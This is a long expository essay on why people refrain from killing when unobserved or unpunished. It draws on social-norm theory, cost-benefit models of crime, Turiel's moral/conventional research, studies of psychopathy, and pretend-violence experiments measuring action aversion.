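| | Partner is peaceful | Partner is ready to kill |
|---|---|---|
| Stay peaceful | 2 | 0 − 2*k* |
| Be ready to kill | 3 − 2*k* | 1 |

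If *k* is zero, a prospector does better to be ready to kill, whatever his partner does. Once *k* exceeds one half, he does better to leave a peaceful partner alone, but still does better to be ready to kill a partner who is ready to kill him. The norm has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game with two stable outcomes. Either both men are peaceful or both are ready to kill, and neither gains by changing on his own.

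Which outcome they reach depends on what they expect. Let *p* be the chance that the partner is peaceful. Comparing the averages of the two rows shows that staying peaceful is better when

*p* > 1/2 + 1/(4*k*)

A man with a *k* of 1 needs to be more than 75 per cent sure that his partner is not a killer, and a man with a *k* of 5 more than 55 per cent. The figure never falls to 50 per cent, however large *k* becomes, so even someone extremely sensitive to the norm will prepare to kill a partner he thinks is more likely than not to be a killer. This is because, in the formula, people mind being the victim of a breach as much as committing one.

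The formula has no term for being seen, but *k* covers several motives, and secrecy affects them differently. If a man's *k* reflects fear of what the other prospectors would do to him, it falls to zero when he is sure they won't find out, but it can stay the same if it reflects his acceptance that they are right to expect peace.

The formula may look like a description of kindness, since it counts the victim's loss. *The Rules We Live By* proposes distinguishing kindness from norm-following by making people choose between cheating a partner and being cheated, with little money at stake. A benevolent person should prefer to be cheated. Someone who is only following a norm of cooperation has no reason to prefer that, because the norm requires cooperation only with people who cooperate back.

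### Whether the ban on killing is a social norm

Habits, conventions and moral rules don't fit Bicchieri's definition of a social norm because people follow them for different reasons. People keep a habit, such as brushing their teeth or wearing a coat in winter, whether or not anyone else does. They follow a convention, such as driving on the right, because others do, but they need no pressure to comply because matching others is already in their interest. As with habits, other people's behaviour isn't the reason people keep moral rules, but moral rules can demand a real sacrifice, and people feel committed to them.

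Bicchieri treats the ban on killing as a moral rule. She writes that even in a state of nature without rules or rights, she would feel repugnance at taking a life. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) notes that someone who hasn't paid his dues can reasonably say that nobody else pays, but few people would accept the same excuse from a soldier who had raped and killed prisoners.

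The excuse test shows how people judge killers, but it is weaker evidence of what restrains people from killing. A soldier might have killed because the others did, even if he knows that this is no excuse. Bicchieri raises a similar doubt in a footnote to the earlier chapter. She suggests that in a community where murder happened daily and most people condoned it, a newcomer would probably resist violence at first, then react to it, and finally commit it himself. She cites the testimony of concentration camp survivors and the recollections of SS officers.

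Fear, rather than norms, may explain part of that slide. People who live among murderers have good reason to fear for their lives, and someone who kills in self-defence may still believe that murder is wrong. A cleaner test is whether someone who learns that everyone else kills victims who threaten nobody, such as the sick old man with his bag of gold, would do the same.

Bicchieri holds that whether a rule is social or moral depends on people's attitude to it, so the same ban on killing could be a social norm for one prospector and a moral rule for his partner. The two would behave identically until the other prospectors started killing. People's attitude to the ban can also depend on the victim. Most people would probably refuse to kill a child whatever their neighbours did, but many societies have had norms that permitted killing an enemy or an adulterer.

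### Shared attitudes, shame and internalised norms

Other theorists think Bicchieri puts too much weight on expectations. Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood argued in 2013 that a norm consists of shared attitudes. On their account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a principle is a norm in a group if many members personally support it and many know that many others do too. They think norms mainly serve to make people accountable to each other.

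The two theories disagree about a firm where everyone stays until eight because each person wrongly thinks the others approve of it. For Bicchieri this can be a social norm, because the staff have the expectations her theory requires. For Brennan and his colleagues it isn't one, because hardly anyone supports it. A practice without real support might collapse easily. If the staff told each other what they really thought, they could quickly stop staying late. People do support the norm against killing, so learning each other's real opinions would give them no reason to abandon it.

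The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster explained compliance mainly through emotions, arguing that guilt and shame can make people comply even when nobody is watching. Bicchieri replies that guilt depends on expectations too. Someone who lives among people who often lie to him would feel no guilt about lying back, even if they told him they expected the truth. She concludes that people are motivated by accepting an expectation as legitimate, and that guilt is a sign of this acceptance. Her reply is plausible for lying but less so for killing. A man who killed a harmless stranger in a lawless place might well feel terrible about it, even though nobody there had expected him to refrain.

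The American sociologist Talcott Parsons thought that people follow norms mainly because of their upbringing. In his view, children absorb the values of their parents and society until they need to follow the rules and feel guilt or shame when they break them. External sanctions then no longer matter. If Parsons were right about norms in general, norms would change slowly, and people would generally act on their own normative beliefs and pay little attention to what others did.

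Attitudes to smoking in public changed within a few decades, and studies of honesty have often found little connection between what people believe and what they do. People can also treat others better than their stated attitudes suggest. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and almost every hotel and restaurant served them. When he later wrote to the same places, more than nine in ten of those that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests.

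Bicchieri accepts that people internalise some norms in the way Parsons described, such as the norm against harming others for no reason. She says most people don't even consider doing so an option. But she thinks they internalise ordinary social norms in a weaker sense, by learning them as default rules that save thought. They apply a rule automatically in familiar situations and drop it when they find they are losing too much by following it. A man who had only a default rule against killing might leave the ring of Gyges unused for a while, then gradually notice what he was losing by following the rule.

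In *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, Daniel Kelly and Taylor Davis argue that internalised norms are more powerful than this. They build on Sripada and Stich's model, in which people are motivated to follow norms as ends in themselves. One part of the mind picks up norms by noticing which behaviour other people reward and punish, and children as young as three look for such clues. Learners tend to copy the majority and people with high status. Another part stores the norms and produces the urge to comply with them and to punish people who don't.

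On this view, Bicchieri is wrong to treat the motivation to follow a rule for its own sake as special to morality, since people can feel it about grammar or table manners. Kelly and Davis point out that this motivation doesn't make compliance unconditional, because other motives can still outweigh it.

In their account, punishment both enforces norms and teaches them, because people learn norms partly by seeing whom others punish. A generation that grew up without seeing anyone punished for murder would have less evidence than earlier generations that it was forbidden, though they would still learn a good deal from seeing people grieve for the victims.

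### Who punishes, and at what cost

Most punishment for breaking social norms comes from ordinary people, who gossip, complain, or stop inviting the offender. Punishing someone is at least awkward, and confronting a killer could get them killed. Everyone in the camp benefits if somebody deals with a murderer, but each prospector would rather leave it to the others. The political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested that groups solve this with a further norm of punishing people who fail to punish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this raises the same problem again, since somebody has to enforce the further norm.

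The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed in 2002 that many people will punish anyway. They put 240 students in Zurich into anonymous groups of four. Each student received 20 money units to keep or contribute to a common pool, and every unit in the pool paid 0.4 units to each of the four members. If all four contributed everything, each ended with 32 units, and if nobody contributed, each kept 20. If three contributed everything and the fourth contributed nothing, the fourth ended with 44 units and the others with 24 each.

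In one version of the experiment, the students could punish each other after seeing the contributions. According to Macmillan's textbook summary, *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a student paid one unit to take three from somebody else. A lone free rider gained 12 units by contributing nothing, so the rest of the group had to spend more than 4 units between them to make free riding unprofitable. They could expect no return on that money, because Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups every round so that no two students met twice. Any improvement in the free rider's behaviour would benefit students in later groups instead.

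More than four in five students still punished someone at least once in six rounds. Most of the punishment came from above-average contributors and targeted below-average ones. Contributions rose from round to round when punishment was possible and fell when it wasn't. In the last round with punishment, over three-quarters of the students contributed at least 16 of their 20 units, whereas in the last round without it, about three-quarters contributed 5 or fewer.

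The fall in contributions suggests that a norm of contributing cannot survive for long on goodwill. One explanation, from Bicchieri's theory, is that people begin by following the norm and stop once they see others breaking it. But the punishers gave up money to enforce a norm on people they would never meet again, with no reward or reputation to gain. When Fehr and Gächter asked students how they would feel about a free rider, they mostly reported anger, which fits the second of the two urges that Kelly and Davis describe. The stakes were small, however, and keeping one's own money is a much milder offence than attacking somebody.

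People sometimes punish cooperators as well as free riders. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar experiment, published in 2008, with 1,120 participants in 16 cities. The groups stayed together for ten rounds. Participants in Athens and Muscat often punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, but this was rare in Boston and Melbourne. Some of this punishment was probably revenge by free riders who had been punished in an earlier round. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from about 18 units in Boston to under 6 in Athens. Punishment of cooperators was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation.

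Punishment supports whatever norms the punishers favour. Kelly and Davis note that in evolutionary models it can stabilise any norm, however cruel or pointless, which would include a norm that demands violence. They think norms that appeal to empathy or an aversion to needless harm spread a little more easily, which slowly pushes norms away from cruelty.

Revenge is also the obvious danger when ordinary people punish killing. The victim's brother kills the murderer, the murderer's cousin kills the brother, and each of them thinks he is enforcing the norm. Police and courts reduce this risk by taking over the burden of punishment and making it harder to retaliate against the punisher.

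### Adding up the restraints

The American economist Gary Becker treated crime in 1968 as a choice between expected costs and benefits. A version that includes informal sanctions and conscience can be written for the man on the cliff path. He refrains if

*pL* + *qI* + *C* > *G*

*G* is what he gains by killing his colleague. *L* is how bad the legal penalty would be for him, and *p* is the chance that he receives it. *I* is how bad disgrace or revenge would be, and *q* is the chance that he faces either, which may be higher than *p* because people can shun a man no court has convicted. *C* is the psychological burden of killing, including guilt and his reluctance to kill at all, which he bears whether or not anyone finds out.

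Suppose the promotion is worth 100 to him, prison would cost him 1,000 with a probability of 20 per cent, and disgrace would cost him 300 with a probability of 30 per cent. The expected sanctions are then 200 plus 90. Three men who differ only in conscience would face these totals:

| | Internal cost | Total with sanctions | Total without sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong conscience | 5,000 | 5,290 | 5,000 |
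| Weak conscience | 60 | 350 | 60 |
| No conscience | 0 | 290 | 0 |

All three refrain while the sanctions are in place, because every total is above 100. When the sanctions drop to zero, the first man still refrains and the other two push.

In this calculation, a moderate threat can also be enough to deter someone. If *q* stays one and a half times as large as *p*, the man with no conscience refrains as long as his chance of prison is above about 7 per cent. The man with a weak conscience refrains as long as the chance is above about 3 per cent, because his reluctance offsets more than half of the gain.

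One drawback of writing conscience as a number is that it implies everyone has a price. The first man would kill for a gain of 6,000. Kant would have objected that a person's life doesn't belong in such a sum, and the people Toby and Wikström described never get as far as calculating. Bicchieri answers part of this objection by treating cost-benefit models as reconstructions of choices, which need not describe anyone's conscious thoughts. The models still have to predict behaviour correctly, and one that contained only sanctions would wrongly predict that people always cheat when nobody can catch them.

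### When sanctions change the conscience

The table is based on the assumption that the internal cost stays the same when the sanctions disappear. A study of Israeli day-care centres gives a reason to doubt this. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten centres in Haifa for 20 weeks and counted the parents who collected their children late. After four weeks, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about three dollars, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. The other four never had a fine. The number of late parents roughly doubled in the centres with the fine. These centres dropped it after the sixteenth week, but lateness stayed at the higher level.

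Adding up motives of fixed strength can't explain this. Suppose another quarter of an hour at work is worth 15 shekels to a mother, and she would pay 20 to avoid the guilt of keeping a teacher waiting. She arrives on time. A 10-shekel fine should make her even more punctual, because she would now pay 30 to avoid being late. If she starts coming late instead, her guilt must have fallen below 5. Suppose it has fallen to 3 and stays there. With the fine, she would pay 13 shekels to avoid being late, and without it, 3. Both are less than 15, so she keeps coming late after the fine is removed.

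Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. The first, reflected in their title, is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. The second doesn't involve guilt. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were often late, and might have feared that the centre would expel their child. They could infer from a fine of 10 shekels that nothing much worse would happen. The study can't separate the two explanations, but in both, a new penalty weakened an existing restraint.

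The more likely danger in abolishing the penalty for murder is the one Andenaes and Toby described, in which people see killers go unpunished and gradually come to think that killing matters less. The day-care study doesn't show that abolition would make people more reluctant to kill, because the day-care fine was small and looked like a charge, whereas a life sentence is severe and expresses condemnation. A state that let people kill for a fixed fee would be closer to the day-care centres.

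The size of this effect would determine how many more people killed. Suppose a fourth man has an internal cost of 150. In the fog, he won't kill for a promotion worth 100, even if he is certain nobody will find out. If murder went unpunished for ten years and his internal cost fell to 80, he would kill for it. A forecast that removed the sanctions but left everyone's conscience unchanged would wrongly predict that he refrains. Gneezy and Rustichini's figures can't show how far internal costs would fall, and homicide records from places where policing has broken down are better evidence.

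## Whether people think killing is wrong only because of rules

Bicchieri called the ban on killing a moral rule, meaning people would follow it whatever everyone else did. If she is right, people should also think killing would be wrong in a place with no rule against it. Psychologists have studied such beliefs since the 1970s, mostly by asking small children about hitting.

### Turiel's test

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that until about the age of six, a child understands "wrong" to mean little more than "likely to get you punished". Such a child would see nothing wrong with using the ring of Gyges. Kohlberg's student, the American psychologist Elliot Turiel, suspected that children could tell a harmful act from a merely forbidden one much earlier.

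His test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes in detail, starts with a short story about somebody misbehaving, such as a child who pushes another off a swing or one who comes to school in pyjamas. If the listener says this was wrong, the interviewer asks whether it would still be wrong if the school had no rule against it, if the teacher said it was fine, or if it happened at another school or in another country. The interviewer also asks why it is wrong.

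Turiel judged that a child saw an act as morally wrong if the child said it would be wrong anywhere, even if the teacher allowed it. Children usually explained that such acts hurt someone or were unfair. If the child said the act would be fine once the teacher allowed it, and talked about rules or getting into trouble, Turiel judged that the child saw it as a breach of convention. This difference in children's answers is called the moral/conventional distinction.

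Most children answered as Turiel expected, often before they turned four. In *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, Sackris recounts Turiel's interview with a five-year-old boy who thought hitting would be wrong even at a school that allowed it, because it would harm other children. The boy said that a child who wanted to go naked on warm days could do so at a school with no rule against it, "because it is the rule". *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* counts more than 100 studies in this tradition and reports that even three-year-olds call hitting wrong when teachers or parents permit it.

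### Hitting when the teacher isn't looking

One version of the test resembles the story of the ring of Gyges. Smetana, Jambon and colleagues (2012), in *Reciprocal Associations Between Young Children's Developing Moral Judgments and Theory of Mind*, interviewed 70 American children three times over a year. At the start, the youngest was not yet two and a half and the oldest was just over four. The children looked at drawings of hitting, shoving, teasing and name-calling, and one question was whether the act would be OK if the teacher didn't see it. The table gives the percentage of answers that still condemned the act.

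| Question | Average age 3.4 | Average age 3.9 | Average age 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it OK? | 93 | 96 | 98 |
| What if the teacher didn't see? | 80 | 86 | 92 |
| What if nobody had ever said it was wrong? | 87 | 86 | 90 |
| What if all the teachers said children could do it? | 69 | 65 | 63 |
| What about at home or at another school? | 81 | 86 | 87 |

Permission mattered more to these children than secrecy, which made little difference, and less as they got older. About a third of the answers accepted the act once all the teachers had agreed to it, and that share didn't shrink over the year. Children who better understood other people's beliefs and feelings were more likely to say, six months later, that the teachers could change the rule. That answer may be partly sensible, since name-calling can be a harmless game when everyone has agreed to it. The averages combine name-calling with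 hitting, so we can't tell from them how many children thought teachers could make hitting acceptable.

The test depends on comparing harmful acts with breaches of convention, so the third of answers that deferred to the teachers can't be judged alone. In a second paper on these children, *Developmental changes and individual differences in young children's moral judgments*, Smetana, Rote and colleagues report that the children already separated the two kinds of act at the first interview on every criterion except deserved punishment, where only the older ones did.

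Other researchers have not always found this. Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026), in *No Fair!*, asked 30 American four-year-olds whether things they had just called bad would be okay if their teacher said so. The children said no 70 per cent of the time for acts like hitting and hair-pulling, and 64 per cent of the time for acts like wearing pyjamas to school. The difference could easily be due to chance, although the children did rate the harmful acts as worse.

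The sample was small, and a four-year-old who has just called something bad may stick to that answer. But the study tested the central prediction of Turiel's theory on its standard examples, and the same research group had failed to confirm that prediction once before. Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker reported a related problem in 2002. When they chose moral and conventional acts that children considered equally serious, the children stopped treating them differently. Young children may know that hitting is more serious than wearing pyjamas without having a firm view about what a teacher can authorise.

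Children's sense that hitting is more serious than breaking a convention seems to have something to do with the victim. In *Following My Head and My Heart*, Ball, Smetana and Sturge-Apple (2016) had an experimenter pretend to bang a knee on a table in front of 108 children aged three and a half. The researchers measured empathy by combining the children's reactions with their mothers' reports of how sympathetic they were. More empathetic children rated harmful acts, but not breaches of convention, as more serious. The link was clearest for psychological harm, perhaps because nearly all children this age already condemn physical harm.

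For religious children, God is a much higher authority than a teacher. In a study published in 1993, Larry Nucci and Turiel asked Christian and Jewish children whether God could make stealing or hitting right. Most said that these acts would still be wrong, but they thought that rules such as the one against working on the Sabbath depended on God's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Orthodox Jewish children also thought some religious rules held regardless of authority, even though breaking them harmed nobody. But they didn't think those rules applied to everyone.

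### Wrongs without victims

If people talk this way about rules that protect nobody, then saying "it would be wrong whatever the law said" does not prove concern for a victim. The speaker may only have absorbed a norm thoroughly.

In the 1980s the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues asked Hindus living around a temple in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar about a man who had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father died. The Hindus thought this was seriously wrong, whatever the local custom. Americans living near the University of Chicago saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel and his colleagues replied that the Hindus believed eating the chicken would keep the father's soul from salvation, so they thought the act harmed him.

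The psychologist Jonathan Haidt then used stories without a victim, and asked people whether anyone was hurt. In one, a family eats its dog after a car kills it. In another, a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it. Many people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, especially poorer people, condemned these acts anyway. But Haidt asked whether the person should be stopped or punished, and people are willing to punish breaches of convention too. More recently, Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues used questions closer to Turiel's and still found that people gave moral answers about many acts they considered harmless.

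The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks strong emotion explains why people judge some acts wrong even when an authority allows them. In his experiment, people said that a dinner guest shouldn't spit in his water glass and then drink from it, even if the host allowed it. Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked whether anyone was worse off, and 71 per cent of participants thought the other guests were. They concluded that people objected to the spitting because they thought it harmed others. They suggested that humans may be born with something like the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, a ban on harming people that no authority can lift.

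### Harm that authorities allow

A ban like that would make harmful acts wrong everywhere and under any authority. But until 2007, researchers had tested this almost entirely with playground offences, even when they questioned psychopathic murderers in prison. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) presented less childish cases to 1,635 volunteers in an online survey. Each volunteer read two versions of one story and said whether the act in each was OK.

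In one story, a ship's officer gives a sailor five lashes for being drunk on watch. Many people accepted this 300 years ago, when whipping was normal, but not on an American cargo ship in 2004. In six other stories, the researchers changed whether an authority had forbidden the act:

| Harmful act | Said it was OK when not forbidden | Said it was OK when forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in training | 58% | 9% |
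| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

These figures are a serious problem for the claim that people treat all harm as wrong regardless of authority. Hitting was Turiel's standard example, and about half of these adults accepted it when nobody had banned it. For most of the stories, the results also changed with the order in which people read the two versions, so many participants probably didn't have settled opinions.

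But the ban changed more than whether the act was allowed. When the Pentagon forbids the abuse of trainees, a sergeant who carries on is disobeying orders as well as hurting people. When it approves, readers can assume that the abuse serves some purpose in training and that recruits know what to expect. Someone who thinks pointless cruelty is wrong everywhere could judge the two cases differently without contradiction. In four of the six stories, most people rejected the act even when it was allowed.

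The slavery result is weaker still. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between judgements of ancient and modern slavery dramatic, but nearly all participants condemned both. Only 11 per cent accepted slavery in Greece and Rome, and 7 per cent accepted it in the American South.

Critics, including the psychologists Paulo Sousa and Jared Piazza, replied that Turiel's theory is about harms people see as unjust, so it doesn't cover the judgment of a reader who thinks the drunken sailor deserved it. Daniel Fessler and colleagues, who included some of the 2007 team, then compared seven societies and found that people judged harmful acts less bad when they happened long ago or far away. This counts somewhat against Turiel's theory, though people can think an act less bad without thinking it acceptable.

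The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is "very much an open question" whether Turiel's questions pick out a natural category of moral judgements, and that it is also unsettled whether his definition of morality holds across cultures. Sackris argues for giving up the distinction between moral and conventional rules. He thinks people simply care about some norms more than others, and that how much they care depends more on the context in which they consider a norm than on its content.

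None of the 2007 stories involved killing someone for gain. In 1991, Turiel and two colleagues interviewed American students about disputed issues such as abortion, using killing and rape as clear examples of moral wrongs. Many of the students who condemned abortion cited harm to the unborn child. So people can agree that killing is wrong whatever the law says and still disagree about whose death counts as a wrongful killing.

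Few people would probably accept pushing a colleague off a cliff for a promotion just because the law allowed it. This is much less certain for killings that an authority presents as necessary, since the military story shows how much approval can change people's views about harm.

### Knowing that it is wrong and not caring

Suppose the man on the cliff path believes that pushing his colleague would be wrong even in a country with no laws. Philosophers disagree about whether that belief gives him any motive to hold back.

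Motivational internalists think that a moral judgement motivates by itself, without a separate desire. Motivational externalists think that it motivates only in combination with a desire, such as wanting to do the right thing or wanting the other person to live. On the externalist view, there could be an amoralist, someone who knows that killing is wrong and doesn't care at all. Internalists typically say that such a person is impossible. If he feels no reluctance to kill, they argue, he is either insincere or using the word "wrong" in what the British philosopher R. M. Hare called an "inverted commas" sense, to mean what other people call wrong.

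This matters less for the colleague's safety than it might seem, because neither theory makes it possible to tell from the man's words alone whether he will push. Many internalists allow that other motives can outweigh the moral one, so even if they are right, he may feel a twinge and push anyway. If he pushes without a twinge, an internalist will conclude that he never really judged it wrong. The two sides can therefore disagree about how to describe the man even when they agree about everything he says, feels and does.

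### What psychopathy adds

Psychopaths look like real amoralists because they usually reason normally and know the rules, but often harm people and feel no guilt about it. Clinicians diagnose them with a checklist devised by the psychologist Robert Hare.

In 1995 the British psychologist James Blair gave a version of Turiel's test to ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic offenders, all in custody on charges of murder or manslaughter. The non-psychopathic offenders answered much as other adults do. The psychopathic offenders didn't distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Blair thought they lacked a mechanism that stops most people from being violent when they see someone in distress. Sackris says researchers were abandoning this idea by the mid-2000s.

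Many philosophers concluded that psychopaths don't make real moral judgements, so they wouldn't be amoralists or threaten internalism. Neil Levy argued that for a psychopath, hurting someone is wrong only in the way that double-parking is wrong. Blair's results don't fit that description very well. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, the psychopathic offenders tended to say that no offence was acceptable, no matter who allowed it. They treated talking in class like hitting, rather than the other way round. They may have been confused, but prisoners also have an obvious reason to sound as strict as possible about rules.

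In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) had 109 imprisoned offenders sort acts into moral and conventional wrongs, so that they could not condemn everything equally. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, though some individual components of psychopathy did, as did some unrelated factors. This is better evidence than Blair's study, because the sample was more than five times as large and the method was harder to cheat, but it doesn't prove that psychopaths understand morality perfectly. Blair tested only 20 offenders, yet Sackris counted 1,830 citations of his paper.

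In 2013, Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reviewed studies that used six kinds of test to examine moral judgement in psychopaths. They concluded that if psychopaths have any deficits in moral judgement, these are far subtler than their behaviour would suggest.

Some later studies do find differences. In *When the killing has been done*, people with more psychopathic traits thought it more morally appropriate to kill for some further purpose, and were more understanding of selfish killers. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that psychopathic traits affect some judgements about making other people suffer. Results may differ between studies partly because psychopathy has several components. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that four parts of the standard psychopathy checklist had contrasting links with moral decisions, which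 could cancel out in a total score.

*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study relevant to what R. M. Hare called the "inverted commas" use of moral words, in which a speaker calls something wrong only to report that others think it is. Researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathic traits are associated with differences in both people's own standards and their understanding of society's. If so, some people who say "killing is wrong" are partly reporting their society's view, and some slightly misunderstand that view.

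The clearest sign that people's choices can vary independently of their moral judgements comes from *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013). Psychopathic traits were related to what people said they would do in a dilemma, but not to what they judged right. This seems to be what an externalist would expect, but an internalist can still say that the judgement produced a motive too weak to affect the choice.

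One possible explanation is a weaker aversion to carrying out harmful acts. In a 2015 study, Indrajeet Patil found that people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to endorse killing one person to save several, which he traced to this weaker aversion. They may know as well as anyone that killing is wrong but find the act less distressing. Patil's data were correlations between questionnaire answers, so they can't establish that the weaker aversion caused the difference. Experiments on harming others can measure the aversion more directly.

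If Patil is right, a psychopath on the cliff path lacks one of the restraints that normally remain when no one will find out, and he probably feels less concern for the victim too. Most psychopaths never kill anyone, but fear of prison may account for more of their restraint than it does for other people's.

### What people say and what they do

Turiel's studies are evidence against the cynical view that people privately think harming others is fine as long as nobody catches them. Even most three-year-olds don't say that. People who excuse a harmful act usually do so because an authority approved it or because it was normal at the time, and neither excuse applies to a killing on the foggy cliff path.

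But all of this evidence consists of what people say, and condemning a hypothetical act requires no sacrifice. What people say can differ widely from what they do. Yucel and colleagues note, for example, that from about the age of three children say everyone should share equally and enforce this on others, yet they often fail to share equally themselves.

The ten offenders in Blair's comparison group had no diagnosis of psychopathy and distinguished moral wrongs from conventional ones about as well as anybody else, yet they were in custody on charges of murder or manslaughter.

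## Experiments on harming others without penalty

It is easy to call an act wrong in an interview, so some researchers have tried to study behaviour more directly. Psychologists have asked volunteers to perform pretend killings and recorded how their bodies reacted. Economists have offered people money to let a mouse die or a charity lose a donation, with no penalty for accepting. Nobody has tested whether people will secretly kill a person, and no ethics committee would allow it, so all of this evidence concerns milder acts.

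### Pretend killings

Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012), in *Simulating Murder*, recruited 108 people for a study of "pretend actions". Some of them had to attack a research assistant. They hit his shin with a hammer, but a pipe under a false trouser leg took the blow. They also smashed a rubber hand that stood in for his with a rock, fired a heavy metal replica gun into his face and drew a rubber knife across his throat. Finally, they smacked a realistic baby doll against a table. Each time, the experimenter repeated that the act was pretend and that nobody would get hurt, then left the room for a minute while the participant held the weapon and thought about using it.

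The researchers measured people's total peripheral resistance during that minute, which is how strongly the blood vessels resist the flow of blood. It rises when small vessels constrict, as they tend to do under stress. They calculated it by dividing average blood pressure by the amount of blood the heart pumps per minute, then multiplying by 80. A resting adult with an average pressure of 90 and a heart that pumps five litres a minute would have a resistance of 1,440.

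A second group watched someone else perform the same attacks. A third made similar movements that did not simulate harm, such as hammering an imaginary nail or sawing at a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife. The table shows the average change from each person's resting level.

| | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Performed the pretend attacks | 75 | 47 |
| Watched them | 34 | 10 |
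| Performed harmless acts | 29 | −28 |

A rise of 75 is small, about 5 per cent for the adult in the example, but it was more than twice the rise among people who only watched. The gap was larger in the first minute, before anyone had done or seen anything, when the averages were 90, 31 and 30.

The watchers saw the same man suffer the same pretend injuries. If people disliked the attacks only because they imagined his pain (outcome aversion), watching should have affected them as much as performing the attacks did. It didn't, and Cushman and colleagues concluded that people also have an action aversion, which doesn't depend on expecting anyone to suffer.

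The evidence for this is limited. The study lost 33 people's physiological data to faulty equipment, experimenters' mistakes and implausible readings. The figure of 75 comes from 34 readings, with up to three from the same person, and the readings varied so much that the groups overlapped heavily. The differences were statistically significant, though not by a wide margin. The groups differed only in how their blood vessels responded, as those who had performed the attacks reported feeling no worse afterwards than those who had watched.

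The researchers also excluded one person who refused to perform any of the acts. This was reasonable because there was nothing to measure, but that person may have had the strongest aversion in the study. Everyone else performed at least some of the acts, although they were free to refuse. Their aversion showed up in blood pressure readings but rarely led them to refuse, at least when they knew the weapon was a toy.

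Another possible explanation is fear of punishment, since people who hit others usually get into trouble and people who watch usually don't. In a later review, *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, Miller and Cushman (2013) accept that fear of retaliation, punishment or condemnation probably contributes to the distress of doing harm, but they doubt that it is the full explanation. If fear did explain the result, the participants' bodies were reacting to sanctions that they knew could not follow. Such a fear might restrain someone who could kill without consequences just as effectively as a conscience would.

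### How an action becomes hard to perform

Miller and Cushman borrow their account of how people acquire action aversion from James Blair, the psychologist who tested moral judgement in psychopathic offenders. Blair thought people are born with an aversion to signs of distress, such as crying. When a small boy hits his sister and she screams, the scream upsets him and he stops. He comes to associate some of that unpleasantness with whatever he had in mind at that moment, including the idea of hitting. After enough screams, the thought of hitting bothers him before he has done anything. He can also learn this by watching other children fight.

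Joshua Greene and other researchers have suggested instead that the aversion is partly innate, because our primate ancestors also hit and shoved each other. Their account has trouble explaining why people are averse to shooting someone, since guns are too recent for people to have evolved an aversion to firing them. Blair's account can explain this, because people learn early what guns do.

It also implies that an unfamiliar way of killing should feel less bad than a familiar one. Kyle Dillon and Cushman tested this by having people perform pretend attacks in familiar and unfamiliar ways. Participants pulled the trigger of a fake gun with either a finger or a string, and they either hit a foot with a hammer or dropped the hammer on it with a rope and pulley. The imagined injury was the same in both versions, but blood pressure rose more before the familiar one.

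People's aversion to a violent act depends on the target as well as the movement, and most don't mind stabbing a watermelon. They seem to respond to how the target looks rather than to what they know about it. They say they would hate to kick a lifelike baby doll or stab a realistic mannequin, although neither can feel anything.

Cushman and colleagues concluded from this that action aversion may offer little protection against the people who can do the most harm, because they rarely have to touch their victims. A person who signs a torture order or presses the button that releases a bomb knows what will follow. But people routinely sign papers and press buttons without witnessing any harm, so they haven't learned to find those movements unpleasant.

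In *Killing for the greater good*, McDonald, Defever and Navarrete (2017) tested this difference with a virtual-reality version of the trolley problem. The 222 student participants stood on a platform above a railway line while a runaway railcar approached five people. In one scene, they could pull a switch to send it towards a single person instead. In another, they could stop it only by walking up to a large man and pushing him off the platform. The students heard the victims scream until the impact. To save the five, 93 per cent pulled the switch, but only 52 per cent pushed the man.

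That looks like action aversion, and the students' skin did show more arousal in the pushing scene. But the arousal doesn't explain their choices very well. On the study's standardised scale, it averaged 0.15 among students who refused to push and 0.12 among those who pushed. A test of whether arousal accounted for the difference between pushing and pulling the switch was not statistically significant. The 52 per cent who pushed also far exceeded the 12 per cent of people in an earlier survey who judged pushing permissible. Perhaps the students found it easier to kill a computer-generated man than to approve of killing an imagined one, or perhaps they treated the experiment as a game. Unlike the man on the cliff path, they were also trying to save lives.

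### Which aversion holds people back

Someone who dislikes both violent acts and the suffering they cause could be restrained by either aversion. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, tried to measure the two separately with a questionnaire. It asked people how much it would upset them to do things that look violent but hurt nobody, such as stabbing a fellow actor in the neck with a stage knife, and how much it would upset them to see somebody else in pain, for instance from stepping on broken glass.

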